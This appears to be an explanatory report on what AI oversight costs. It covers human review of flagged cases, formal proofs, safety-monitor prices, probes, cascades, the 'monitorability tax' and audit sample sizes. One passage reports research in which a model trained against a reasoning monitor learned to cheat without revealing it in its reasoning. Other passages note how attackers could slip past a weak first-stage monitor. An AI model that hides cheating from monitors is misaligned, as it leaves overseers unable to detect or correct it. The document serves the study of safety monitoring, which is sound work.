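- **People don't label a uniform sample.** In the invented service, a uniform sample of 1,090 exchanges has only about a 10% chance of containing any harmful one. The 1,090 flagged exchanges contain 90. Testers can label flagged and unflagged exchanges at different rates and weight the results accordingly. Dorner and colleagues found that, for the newest models, correcting a judge within such groups rarely saved more than half the labels, but their baseline was a sample that already used the groups. *Smarter Sampling for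 LLM Judges* takes up a related problem, which is how many cases people must label to check the judge itself, and which ones.
- **The testers accept some bias.** They can then use the judge's labels alone and need no human labels, but they won't know how wrong the result is.

The theorem also applies only to estimating an average score. It doesn't limit how much review a monitor can save when the aim is to find individual harmful cases, as it is for the monitor in the invented service and the confidence threshold in READY. The theorem counts labels rather than the time each one takes. A judge that pointed people to the relevant passage could make each label quicker, though it might also sway their opinion.

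### Proving: seL4 and the 123 libraries

A proof could replace some human review of software. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, and a small, trusted program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. It doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense along the way, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. The reviewers in the coding experiment had no such checker to correct them when they misread evidence.

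The traditional objection to formal verification is the human time it takes. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof for its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about four hours of expert work per line of C.

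In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* gives seL4, which took 20 person-years, as an example of how much work such proofs used to take. The seL4 proofs and the library proofs establish different things, so multiplying 20 person-years by 123 is not a sound way to estimate how much human work Claude saved.

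The seL4 proof covers functional correctness, which means that the code does what its specification says. In one of Anthropic's examples, a proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is worth proving because memory errors are behind many serious security holes. But a program with no memory errors can still do the wrong thing, such as a payroll program that pays everyone twice. The guarantee also doesn't extend to larger inputs or to uses of the library that the test programs don't cover. The version of seL4 for several processor cores remains unverified, as astrangeattractor notes in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*.

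A fair comparison would have people and AI systems prove the same property of the same code, and would record the human hours spent in each case. Two smaller projects come closer to this.

Category Labs (2026) proved, for a mathematical model of its blockchain, that any transaction the system accepts will be able to pay its fee. The proof took 4 person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The company guesses that AI agents could now cut the work for the same theorem to less than one person-week.

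In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models translated the 1,276 formal statements in a textbook and proved the translations correct. They did 97% without help. People then solved six very hard ones in about 2 person-days, and the models finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken 3 person-months by hand, roughly 30 times as long. The 2 person-days cover only the six manual solutions, not the work of building the software that set the tasks and checked the answers. Building it takes a fixed amount of work, which matters less each time someone reuses the software.

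Both projects suggest that AI has greatly reduced the hours people spend writing proofs. The work of deciding what to prove doesn't shrink in the same way. A checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what anyone wanted. If the specification for the charges task had left out refunds, the agent's faulty code could have passed with a valid proof.

How long people spend on a specification depends on the property. "No memory errors" means much the same for every C library, so people can write the definition once and apply it to all 123. They still have to check that the test programs use each library's important functions and that the size limit is high enough. In lf-lean, software generated the specifications from the original statements. Functional correctness takes more work because someone has to say what each part of a particular program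 should do. The proofs that need the fewest human hours per project are therefore likely to be the ones with a reusable specification.

People may also have to steer the AI. When Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that the tool could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed a human "project manager". The results from 2026 suggest that it now needs much less steering.

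Proof attempts can create new work for people too. Claude had to patch bugs in some of the 123 libraries before it could prove anything about them, and the volunteers who maintain such libraries need time to review patches. In an update on Glasswing, its project to find security flaws with AI, Anthropic says the bottleneck in fixing bugs is people's capacity to assess and report them. If AI systems find flaws faster than maintainers can handle them, cheaper proofs will add to the backlog.

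## Money and the costs that are left out

Computation and labour can be compared by converting both to money. In the hypothetical service from the previous section, reviewers spend 182 hours a day on flags and the monitor needs up to 16 GPU-hours. At $30 an hour for reviewers and $2.39 an hour for a rented H100, the daily cost is $5,460 for labour and up to about $38 for computation.

But prices also change for reasons unrelated to oversight. If the company moves the review to a country where it pays $6 an hour, the bill falls by four fifths, though people still do 182 hours of work. If a report gives only dollars, readers can't tell whether the saving came from lower wages or a better monitor, so it should give the hours and tokens as well.

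### List price, rental price and resource cost

A provider's list price is what it charges any customer, usually per million tokens. A rental price is what a cloud company charges for an hour of a GPU, whether the GPU is busy or idle. The resource cost of oversight is the value of what the resources it uses, such as electricity, chip time and people's time, could have produced otherwise.

List price can differ greatly from resource cost. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* discusses Anthropic's finances as the company prepared to sell shares. If a margin of 85% applied to a monitor call billed at $1, the call would cost the provider 15 cents. Companies calculate margins in different ways, however, and may leave out costs such as training. A provider that counted the monitor call at 15 cents but the protected model at list price would understate its overhead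 nearly sevenfold.

The resource cost also depends on whether the chips would otherwise be idle. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic has committed to pay for billions of dollars' worth of computing, while its customers can leave at any time. If demand fell, a company in that position could run a monitor on idle machines at almost no extra cost. When every machine is busy, the monitor displaces paying customers, and its cost is the lost sales.

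### BELLS-O: 33 monitors with prices

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 monitors from 17 developers. Some are specialized safety classifiers, and others are general language models instructed to label text as harmful or not. The main test of user requests has 1,100 clearly harmful prompts and 300 clearly harmless ones. These are the results for seven of the monitors.

| Monitor | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Seconds per prompt | Price per 1,000 prompts | Price with batching |
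|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (local) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 | $0.004 |
| gpt-oss-120b (hosted) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.064 | included |
| Ministral 3B (hosted) | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.029 | included |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B (local) | 92.7% | 0.7% | 0.19 | $0.13 | $0.0008 |
| Lakera Guard (hosted) | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 | free | free |
| GPT-5.2 (hosted) | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 | $0.49 | included |
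| omni-moderation (hosted) | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 | free | free |

The first three monitors didn't differ significantly in catch rate. The median specialized monitor was about five times as fast as the median general model, but neither group was consistently cheaper.

The cost of a hosted monitor is the number of tokens multiplied by the provider's list price. For a local monitor, it is the processing time multiplied by $2.39 an hour for an H100 that handles one prompt at a time. This puts local monitors at a disadvantage, because hosted providers batch many customers' requests and their list prices reflect the saving.

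Waibl and colleagues therefore also ran ten local monitors in batches of 512 on an A100, an older GPU that rents for $1.50 an hour. The monitors' prices fell by a median factor of 26, with a range from 3 to 158. Qwen3Guard 8B had cost twice as much as gpt-oss-120b, and with this setup it cost about a fifteenth as much. The A100's lower rental price accounts for a factor of 1.59. The remaining factor of about 16 understates the benefit of batching, because the A100 is also slower.

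The 158-fold saving for Qwen3Guard 0.6B looks inflated. Working alone, this monitor took 0.19 seconds per prompt, the same as a version 13 times its size. Yet it took only 0.05 seconds to check a prompt together with an answer, which is a longer text. Something other than the model's computation probably took up most of the 0.19 seconds. For prompts with answers, the saving was 22-fold.

Neither local price includes idle time. Suppose a small service checks 10,000 prompts a day with Qwen3Guard 8B. The one-at-a-time price is $1.29, but renting an H100 all day costs $57. GPT-5.2 would check them for $4.93, even though it has the highest price in the table. At a million prompts a day, GPT-5.2 would cost $493 and gpt-oss-120b $64, while renting an A100 all day costs $36. About 12 prompts would arrive each second, too few to fill batches of 512 without a long wait, but one A100 could probably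 keep up by using smaller batches. Ministral 3B would still be slightly cheaper than the A100, at $29.

### Spreading the fixed cost

A monitor's price per prompt also leaves out the cost of building it. The full cost per case is:

cost per case = fixed cost ÷ number of cases overseen + marginal cost

Suppose a company is choosing between a probe and a prompted language model. The probe costs $30,000 to build, including labelled examples, engineers' time and testing, and almost nothing per case after that. The prompted model costs $2,000 to set up and test, then $0.50 per 1,000 cases. This table gives the full cost per 1,000 cases.

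| Cases overseen | Probe | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $30.00 | $2.50 |
| 56 million | $0.54 | $0.54 |
| 500 million | $0.06 | $0.50 |

At a million cases, the probe costs twelve times as much as the prompted model, though its marginal cost is close to zero. The probe becomes cheaper only after 56 million cases.

A probe also reads one particular model's activations, so the company has to rebuild the probe when it replaces that model. Suppose a rebuild costs $20,000, because some of the labelled examples are reusable, while retesting the prompted model costs $1,000. The service handles 10 million cases a month. If the company keeps the same protected model all year, the probe costs $30,000 and the prompted model $62,000. If it changes the protected model every three months, the probe needs three rebuilds and costs $90,000, against $65,000 for the prompted model. The probe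 becomes more expensive because a rebuild pays for itself only after 38 million cases, and each version of the protected model is replaced after 30 million.

The break-even point also rises as the prompted model gets cheaper to run. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) reports that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on a benchmark has been falling 9- to 900-fold a year. If the prompted model became nine times cheaper to run, a rebuild would need 342 million cases to pay for itself. A company that expects such a fall has less reason to invest in a probe, unless it also needs the probe's speed.

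### Costs that no meter records

A computing bill doesn't include the cost of refusing harmless requests. Lakera Guard and GPT-5.2 have almost the same catch rate, but Lakera Guard flagged 20.3% of the harmless prompts and GPT-5.2 flagged 0.3%. If a service with a million harmless requests a day refused everything its monitor flagged, it would wrongly refuse about 200,000 more requests a day with Lakera Guard, which is free, than with GPT-5.2, which costs $493 a day. GPT-5.2 is therefore the better buy if avoiding a wrong refusal is worth more than about a quarter of a cent. The test has only 300 harmless prompts, so real requests may produce different rates. Even a measured rate of 0.0% is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3%, or 13,000 wrong refusals a day.

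**Privacy.** A hosted monitor sends users' conversations outside the company, while a local one can keep them inside. In the small service above, the local monitor costs $57 a day and GPT-5.2 costs about $5. An operator that chooses the local monitor to protect its users' privacy therefore pays about $52 a day more. If it chooses GPT-5.2, its accounts show the saving but not the loss of privacy.

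Engineers' wages appear in the accounts, but often as general payroll. If two engineers spend a month connecting a monitor to a product, the company should count that month, and the value of any work they dropped, as part of the monitor's fixed cost. The cost of delay is harder to estimate. If a product would earn $1 million a week, a two-week delay for an audit may cost less than $2 million, because some customers will buy it later. The loss is larger if they go to a competitor.

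### The monitorability tax

A developer may also give up some capability, or pay for extra computation, to have a model that is easier to oversee. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls this a monitorability tax. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. The basic score is the monitor's catch rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases it does not flag. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the honest work would score 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

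OpenAI trained a family of models of increasing size, using amounts of computation for their initial training that varied about a hundredfold. It then trained them all further on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, measuring its monitorability on a suite of 13 evaluations and its capability by its average pass rate on three standard tests. This let the researchers compare how monitorable models of different sizes were at the same level of capability.

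Researchers found that a small model that reasons for longer can match the capability of a large model that reasons briefly, and that the small one is easier to monitor. A likely reason is that a larger model can do more of its thinking in its activations, where a monitor that reads text can't see it. However, the small model needs more total computation to match the large one.

OpenAI describes the tax in two ways. If the developer holds capability fixed, the tax is the extra computation. If it holds computation fixed, the large model can reason for longer too, which makes it slightly more capable than the small one but much harder to monitor. The tax is then the capability lost by choosing the small model. Both descriptions are reasonable, but adding the two amounts would count the same tax twice.

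In an invented example of the first version, a 100-billion-parameter model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and a 20-billion-parameter model needs 10,000. By the 2N rule, the large model uses 200 trillion FLOPs and the small one 400 trillion, so the tax is 100%. The small model also produces ten times as much reasoning to monitor. A 4-billion-parameter monitor would use 8 trillion FLOPs on the large model's reasoning and 80 trillion on the small one's, which brings the totals to 208 and 480 trillion and the tax to 131%.

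OpenAI trained each model only once, and its medium-sized model was noticeably off the trend in monitorability. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off may differ on other tasks. The study leaves out how long users wait for an answer, which matters because the small model has to write many more tokens one after another.

Asking follow-up questions may be cheaper than switching to a smaller model. After models had answered, OpenAI asked them about their behaviour, for example whether they had used a hint, and also gave the monitor the reasoning they produced in response. This generally improved monitorability. An operator can limit follow-up questions to cases that need a closer look, whereas switching to a smaller model affects the cost of every answer.

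Developers can also train models to be more monitorable, which turns the tax into a fixed cost for each model version. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to keep more information about their output in their reasoning substantially restored monitorability where the researchers had deliberately damaged it. Training methods differ in cost. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) gave the method that learns from fixed examples four passes over its data but two others only one, because they also had to generate new answers and run a judge or teacher model.

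In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used the term "monitorability tax" differently in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, for what developers give up by not training a model's reasoning to look good. Their monitor caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it saw only actions and outputs. Training a model against such a monitor at first made it more capable, but with more training the model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers may have to avoid putting strong training pressure on the reasoning, and accept slightly weaker models or more expensive answers.

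The baseline in the March paper is the model that the forgone training would have produced, so a developer that skips the training can't measure what it gave up. In the December study, both the small model and the large one exist, so the developer can measure the difference between them.

Newer models may change the size of the tax. A LessWrong post, *astra is hard to monitor*, quotes OpenAI's report that its Astra model is less monitorable than earlier ones. OpenAI has released most of its test datasets and the code for its score, so other developers can measure their models in a similar way (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

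### What a large audit costs

Some of the best public records of evaluation spending come from tests that mainly measure AI agents' abilities rather than their safety. A safety audit also has to run an agent through many long tasks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 at September 2025 token prices, or about $1.84 each.

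That total doesn't include the engineering work. Before the project, setting up one benchmark could take a person-week. The team also had to build software to run hundreds of virtual machines at once. Kapoor and colleagues paid for one agent's runs, then had to discard the results because they discovered from the logs that test data had leaked into the agent. An audit budget should include some money for mistakes like this.

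The median cost of a run can be a poor guide to the total. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of about $800 for testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks. It also reports a total of $46,000 for 242 runs, an average of $190 per benchmark, or about $1,520 for eight. A few expensive runs raise the average, so a budget based on the median would probably be too small. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns of a similar problem with sampling, where the sampled costs may not match the cost of a full benchmark.

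Recent frontier models can cost much more to test. In *EarlyEval* (2026), running the most expensive of three models once through a benchmark of software problems that include images costs more than $2,200. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a cost of $2,829 for the most expensive run of GAIA, a test of general assistants. Running every test on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times to see how consistent the agents are would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

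Checking the results can cost more than producing them. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce 20 research papers, which costs about $8,000 with OpenAI's o1. Using o1 as the judge would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, about twice as much as the attempts. A small model can grade all the attempts for $1,320.

Testers can save money by running only some of the tasks. For benchmarks of simple questions, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that 100 to 200 times less computation gives nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, the reduction is only 2- to 3.5-fold. Both figures apply to ranking models, and an auditor who skips tasks might miss rare misbehaviour. Cottier estimates that thoroughly evaluating AI capabilities costs millions of dollars a year.

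### Costs counted twice and costs passed on

The $40,000 and $46,000 figures mostly describe the same spending. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* calls the second an independent reproduction, but *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* explains that it comes from the leaderboard's own data, after the leaderboard added more runs. Adding them would count most of the runs twice, and their similarity doesn't independently confirm the cost.

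Real duplication is a separate problem. An AI company, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same test on the same model. Adding the four bills gives the correct total, but three of them might have been unnecessary if the first group had published its detailed results. Some repetition is still worth paying for, because an auditor may have good reason not to rely on a company's own tests.

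Double counting can also happen inside one company. A hosted monitor's list price already covers the provider's chips, so a customer shouldn't add an estimate of GPU rental. If three products share a $30,000 probe, they should divide that cost instead of each reporting all of it. Reasoning is harder to divide because a company may have let its model reason at length anyway to get better answers. In that case, only the extra reasoning it adds for monitoring is a cost of oversight.

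A company's accounts also leave out the time and money that oversight takes from its users. If users spent one minute rewording each of the 200,000 extra requests that the free monitor refused each day, they would lose about 3,300 hours a day, 18 times as long as the invented service's reviewers spend on flags. A provider that charges by the token can also pass the monitorability tax on to its customers. In the example above, the small model writes ten times as many tokens. If each token costs a fifth as much, the customer's bill for the answer doubles, and the provider records the increase as revenue.

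## Comparing costs at equal protection

A new monitor can be 25 times cheaper than the old one but also worse, as in the invented chatbot service from the first section. Some of the saving may come from a better design and some from weaker protection, and the cost ratio alone doesn't show how much comes from each. A fair comparison measures what each method costs when both protect equally well.

### Operating points

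Most monitors give each case a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold the operator chooses. Each threshold results in a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, which together are called an operating point. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so almost any monitor can catch 95% of harmful cases if the operator accepts enough false alarms. The simplest fair way to compare two monitors is to set them to the same false-alarm rate and then compare their catch rates and costs.

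Some monitors have only one operating point. A language model that answers yes or no, for example, has no threshold to adjust, and rewording its prompt is a clumsy substitute. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts for their language-model monitors and found that each one reduced either missed attacks or false alarms but increased the other. When one monitor in a comparison is fixed like this, the operator can still adjust the other to match it.

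Accuracy and AUC don't show what share of harmful exchanges a monitor catches at a usable false-alarm rate. In the service with 100 harmful exchanges in a million, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. AUC avoids that problem, but it averages the catch rate over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, and nearly all of those rates are too high to use. Rates below 1% get only a hundredth of the weight.

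Two extreme monitors show how badly comparing AUCs can mislead. Monitor X ranks every harmful case above 99% of the harmless ones but below the other 1%. Monitor Y ranks 90% of the harmful cases above every harmless one and scores the other 10% at random. X has the higher AUC, 0.99 against 0.95, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it catches no harmful cases, while Y catches 90% of them.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a different average in their 2025 study of monitors that need little compute. They averaged the catch rate over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. A perfect monitor would score 1, while X scores about 0.5 and Y about 0.9. They chose this average because they found the catch rate at a single false-alarm rate too noisy. But half of the weight still falls on rates above 1%,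 which would mean more than 10,000 false alarms a day in the invented service.

### The cost of each extra catch

Suppose a company is choosing among three monitors. It sets each to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and tests them on the same 100 harmful cases. Each monitor's computation is given as a percentage of the protected model's computation.

| Monitor | Cost | Harmful cases caught | Average cost per catch | Cost of each extra catch |
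|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 60 | 0.0017 points | 0.0017 points |
| B | 1% | 80 | 0.0125 points | 0.045 points |
| C | 25% | 82 | 0.30 points | 12 points |

Moving from A to B adds 0.9 percentage points of cost and catches 20 more cases, or 0.045 points per additional case. Moving from B to C adds 24 points and catches two more, or 12 points per additional case. C's average of 0.30 points per case looks tolerable only because it includes the 80 cases that B would have caught at a total cost of 1%.

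C can still be worth buying if a missed case does enough harm. If the company spends $10,000 a day on computing for the protected model and receives 100 harmful requests a day, each extra catch costs $1,200. That is far too much to pay to stop a spam email, but probably a low price for stopping someone from building a weapon. The cost per catch rises as harmful requests get rarer, because C reads all the traffic however little of it is harmful. With 100 harmful requests a month instead of 100 a day, each extra catch costs $36,000.

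The company should also compare C with other uses of the same $2,400 a day. At $30 an hour, that would pay for 80 hours of human review, enough to check 480 more flags at ten minutes each. The company could keep B and lower its threshold until it flags 480 more exchanges a day. If this catches more than two extra harmful cases a day, it is a better use of the money than C.

It is also unclear whether C is better than B. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses a standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to turn the number of missed test cases into an upper limit on the true miss rate. The bound assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the harmful traffic. At 95% confidence, the limit is about 28% for B, which missed 20 cases, and 26% for C, which missed 18. Reliably distinguishing an 80% catch rate from an 82% one would take about 6,000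 harmful test cases per monitor.

### The frontier

If we take the test results at face value, A, B and C are all on the cost frontier, the set of methods that no other method beats on both cost and quality. The operator can rule out methods that are off the frontier, but to choose among these three, they still have to decide how much an extra catch is worth.

A mixture of two methods can also beat a third. Suppose monitor D costs 13% and catches 80.5 cases. None of the other three beats it on both measures. But if the company sent half its traffic through B and half through C, it would catch 81 cases on average at the same cost, so D isn't on the frontier. Kramár and colleagues draw their frontier this way, with straight lines between the best operating points. Mixing has a security drawback, because a user whose request is refused can resend it until it reaches the weaker monitor.

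### Cascades

C is expensive mainly because it reads everything. In a cascade, a cheap monitor reads every case and passes the suspicious ones to a dearer one. If the first monitor costs c₁ per case, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share f of all cases, then N cases cost N × c₁ for the first stage and f × N × c₂ for the second. Dividing by N gives the average:

cost per case = c₁ + f × c₂

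If c₁ is close to zero, the cascade costs about f times as much as the second monitor alone. Cunningham and colleagues measure f only on harmless cases because they assume harmful ones are a negligible share of real traffic.

Suppose the company runs A first and C second, and sets A's threshold low enough to pass 10% of the traffic to C. The cascade costs 0.1 + 0.10 × 25, or 2.6%. If A passes on 99% of the harmful cases that C would catch, the cascade catches about 81. Each extra catch relative to B now costs about 1.3 points instead of 12.

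A stricter first stage saves more, but it can miss so many cases that the cascade is no longer worth using. If A passes on only 5% of the traffic, including 97% of the cases that C would catch, the cascade costs 1.35% and catches 79.5, so B costs less and catches more.

A cascade can sometimes catch more harmful cases than its second stage, C, would alone at the same false alarm rate. The cascade flags a harmless case only if both monitors wrongly flag it, so the operator can lower C's threshold without exceeding that rate. If the two monitors tend to make different mistakes, the lower threshold can catch more harmful cases than the first stage causes the system to miss.

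### Two measured cascades

Cunningham and colleagues tested monitors that read only the user's prompt and look for attempts to get information about biological weapons. Claude models wrote about 70,000 training prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test set had about 4,000 dangerous questions disguised in various ways, plus 2,500 prompts that outside testers had used to get harmful answers from a model while attacking an earlier system. Many of the harmless test prompts looked dangerous, so false-alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic.

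The researchers trained separate classifiers of four sizes and compared them with methods that reuse the protected model's activations.

| Monitor | Cost, as a share of the protected model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier, XS | 0.6% | Better than the mean probe |
| Separate classifier, S | 2% | Slightly below the moving-average probe |
| Separate classifier, M | 9% | Above the moving-average probe |
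| Separate classifier, L | 25% | About equal to one retrained layer |
| Mean probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Lowest |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between S and M |
| Suffix probe | 3% | About equal to the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | About equal to L |

The mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt, so a short dangerous passage in a long text can have little effect on the result. The moving-average probe scores each token, smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest smoothed score. It costs the same as the mean probe but is much better at detection. The suffix probe first has the protected model read a question about whether the prompt is dangerous. It costs about 30 times as much as the moving-average probe for similar detection, so it isn't on the frontier.

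At roughly equal detection, the retrained layer costs about a sixth as much as the L classifier. Outsiders can't check this ratio because the costs are illustrative figures used in place of confidential ones. The retrained layer's cost of 4.25% is apparently the suffix question's 3% plus 1.25% for one layer out of 80.

The second stage of each cascade was a classifier as large as the protected model. Using either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of detection. By the formula, a tenfold saving requires the probe to send no more than 9.9% of harmless prompts to the second stage. The limit for the retrained layer is 5.75% because it costs more to run. The probe was the better first stage for budgets below 5% of the large classifier's cost.

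Cunningham and colleagues warn that nobody had attacked these monitors directly. The outside testers were attacking a different system and did not know about the probes. An attacker who gets past the weak first stage never reaches the strong second one, so two systems that perform equally on a fixed test set may give very different protection in use. The tenfold saving has therefore been shown only at equal detection on that test set. Anthropic later built a production system on similar ideas.

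Kramár and colleagues studied requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high and sends the requests in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost.

"Error" here is a weighted average over several test sets. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. These weights are reasonable for a product with few attackers, but an operator who cares more about missed attacks might rank the monitors differently.

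The average can also hide large differences between kinds of attack. The probe the researchers selected had an error of 2.64%, close to Flash's 2.04%. But it missed 26% of the attacks that unfolded over several messages, while Flash missed 14%. The probe missed only 3% of attacks buried in very long prompts, compared with Flash's 6%.

The exact saving is uncertain, but even the smallest estimate is large. The paper gives the share of prompts that reach Flash as 8% in some places and 3% in others. If all prompts cost the same to check, the formula puts the cascade's cost at about a twelfth or a thirty-third of Flash's. A fiftieth would require a share of 2%, so that figure may describe a cheaper point on the frontier, or the prompts that reach Flash may be shorter than average. Most of the error ranges overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade matches Flash than that it beats Flash.

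### When people have to check the flags

Among monitors with the same catch rate, the cheapest can be the most expensive to operate. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges of AI agents that look for security holes in computer systems. Before each of the agent's actions, or tool calls, the judge decides whether the action is within the client's limits. Five professional security testers labelled 4,897 tool calls, of which 7.7% broke the client's limits.

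Caldwell and colleagues recommend two operating points, one for operators who want to limit costs and one for cases where a single violation would be unacceptable. The table adds two other configurations from their results.

| Judge and what it reads | Catch rate | Flags that are correct | Flags per 1,000 calls | Price per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, request and earlier calls (recommended to limit costs) | 87% | 50% | 133 | $3.22 |
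| Claude Opus 4.8, request only (recommended for high stakes) | 94% | 39% | 188 | $4.20 |
| Trinity-Large, request only | 87% | 28% | 241 | $0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, full record | 84% | 46% | 139 | $17.64 |

Opus with the full record is a poor choice, because GLM catches more violations with fewer flags for less than a fifth of the price.

Trinity has the same catch rate as GLM and costs less than a quarter as much, but it raises 108 more flags per 1,000 calls. If a person spends ten minutes checking each flag, the extra flags add 18 hours of work, or $540 at $30 an hour, while using Trinity as the judge saves $2.46.

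Of the two recommended points, Opus catches about five more violations per 1,000 calls than GLM for an extra $0.98, or 18 cents each. For each extra catch, it also raises about ten more flags, which would take about 100 minutes and cost about $50 to review. An operator who expects one violation to do thousands of dollars of damage should still choose Opus.

Caldwell and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt agents, so violations may be rarer in ordinary use. If only one call in 1,000 broke the limits and GLM's catch and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one in 80 of its flags would be correct. The researchers also ran each configuration only once and didn't test whether an agent could deceive the judges.

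### Audits: equal assurance

Two audits give equal assurance if a clean result from either rules out the same failure rate with the same confidence. An audit of 300 runs costs about a tenth as much as one of 3,000, but it supports a weaker claim.

Suppose a model fails in a share p of runs, and each run is independent of the others. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n runs are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out failure rates above p with 95% confidence, the auditor needs enough runs to make this probability 5% or less:

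(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number of runs needed to rule out a given failure rate: 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. At $1.84 per run, the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, these would cost about $550, $5,500 and $55,000. These numbers assume that no run fails. If one does, ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 470 runs.

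Someone has to choose the acceptable failure rate, p, before the audit, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineering alone can't determine it. A public authority has to make that choice, as aviation authorities did when they chose a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion from clean runs alone would take three billion clean runs, or about $5.5 billion at the same price.

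The rule also assumes that prompts are independent, which isn't true of most test suites. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well too. Under a standard correction given by Kaur, 520 prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, are worth only about 153 independent ones. A clean result then rules out failure rates above roughly 2%, instead of 0.57%.

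A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompt in the test. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. The real queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts match real attacks.

### Learning about rare failures from fewer runs

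When failures are rare, nearly every run is clean, and the auditor learns almost nothing from each clean run. Several papers from 2026 describe ways to do more of the runs where failures are likely. Each method needs fewer runs because it adds an assumption, so its run count is comparable with the 3/p rule's only where that assumption holds.

One approach, importance sampling, uses an altered version of the model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each one counts as a thousandth of a failure. Fifty such answers in 500 samples would give an estimated failure rate of 0.01%.

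Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that this takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.01%. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable automatic judge of harm. Each estimate applies to one fixed question, and an innocent rewording of the question can change the estimate by several orders of magnitude. The estimate isn't a 95% upper limit, so comparing 500 samples with the 29,956 runs above doesn't show that the method needs 60 times fewer samples. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, which would contain only one failure on average at a rate of 0.01%, so the check is weak for the rarest failures.

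Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model specifically for the failure being measured. For events rarer than one in ten million, they report an average reduction in computation of more than 800-fold, counting the computation used for training, as a fair comparison should. The 800-fold result comes from simple, checkable events, such as whether certain tokens appear, and the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. The estimates are also rough. With 128 samples on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. Yang and colleagues warn that the altered model may find only some of the ways the original can fail, which makes the estimate unreliable even when the altered model fails often.

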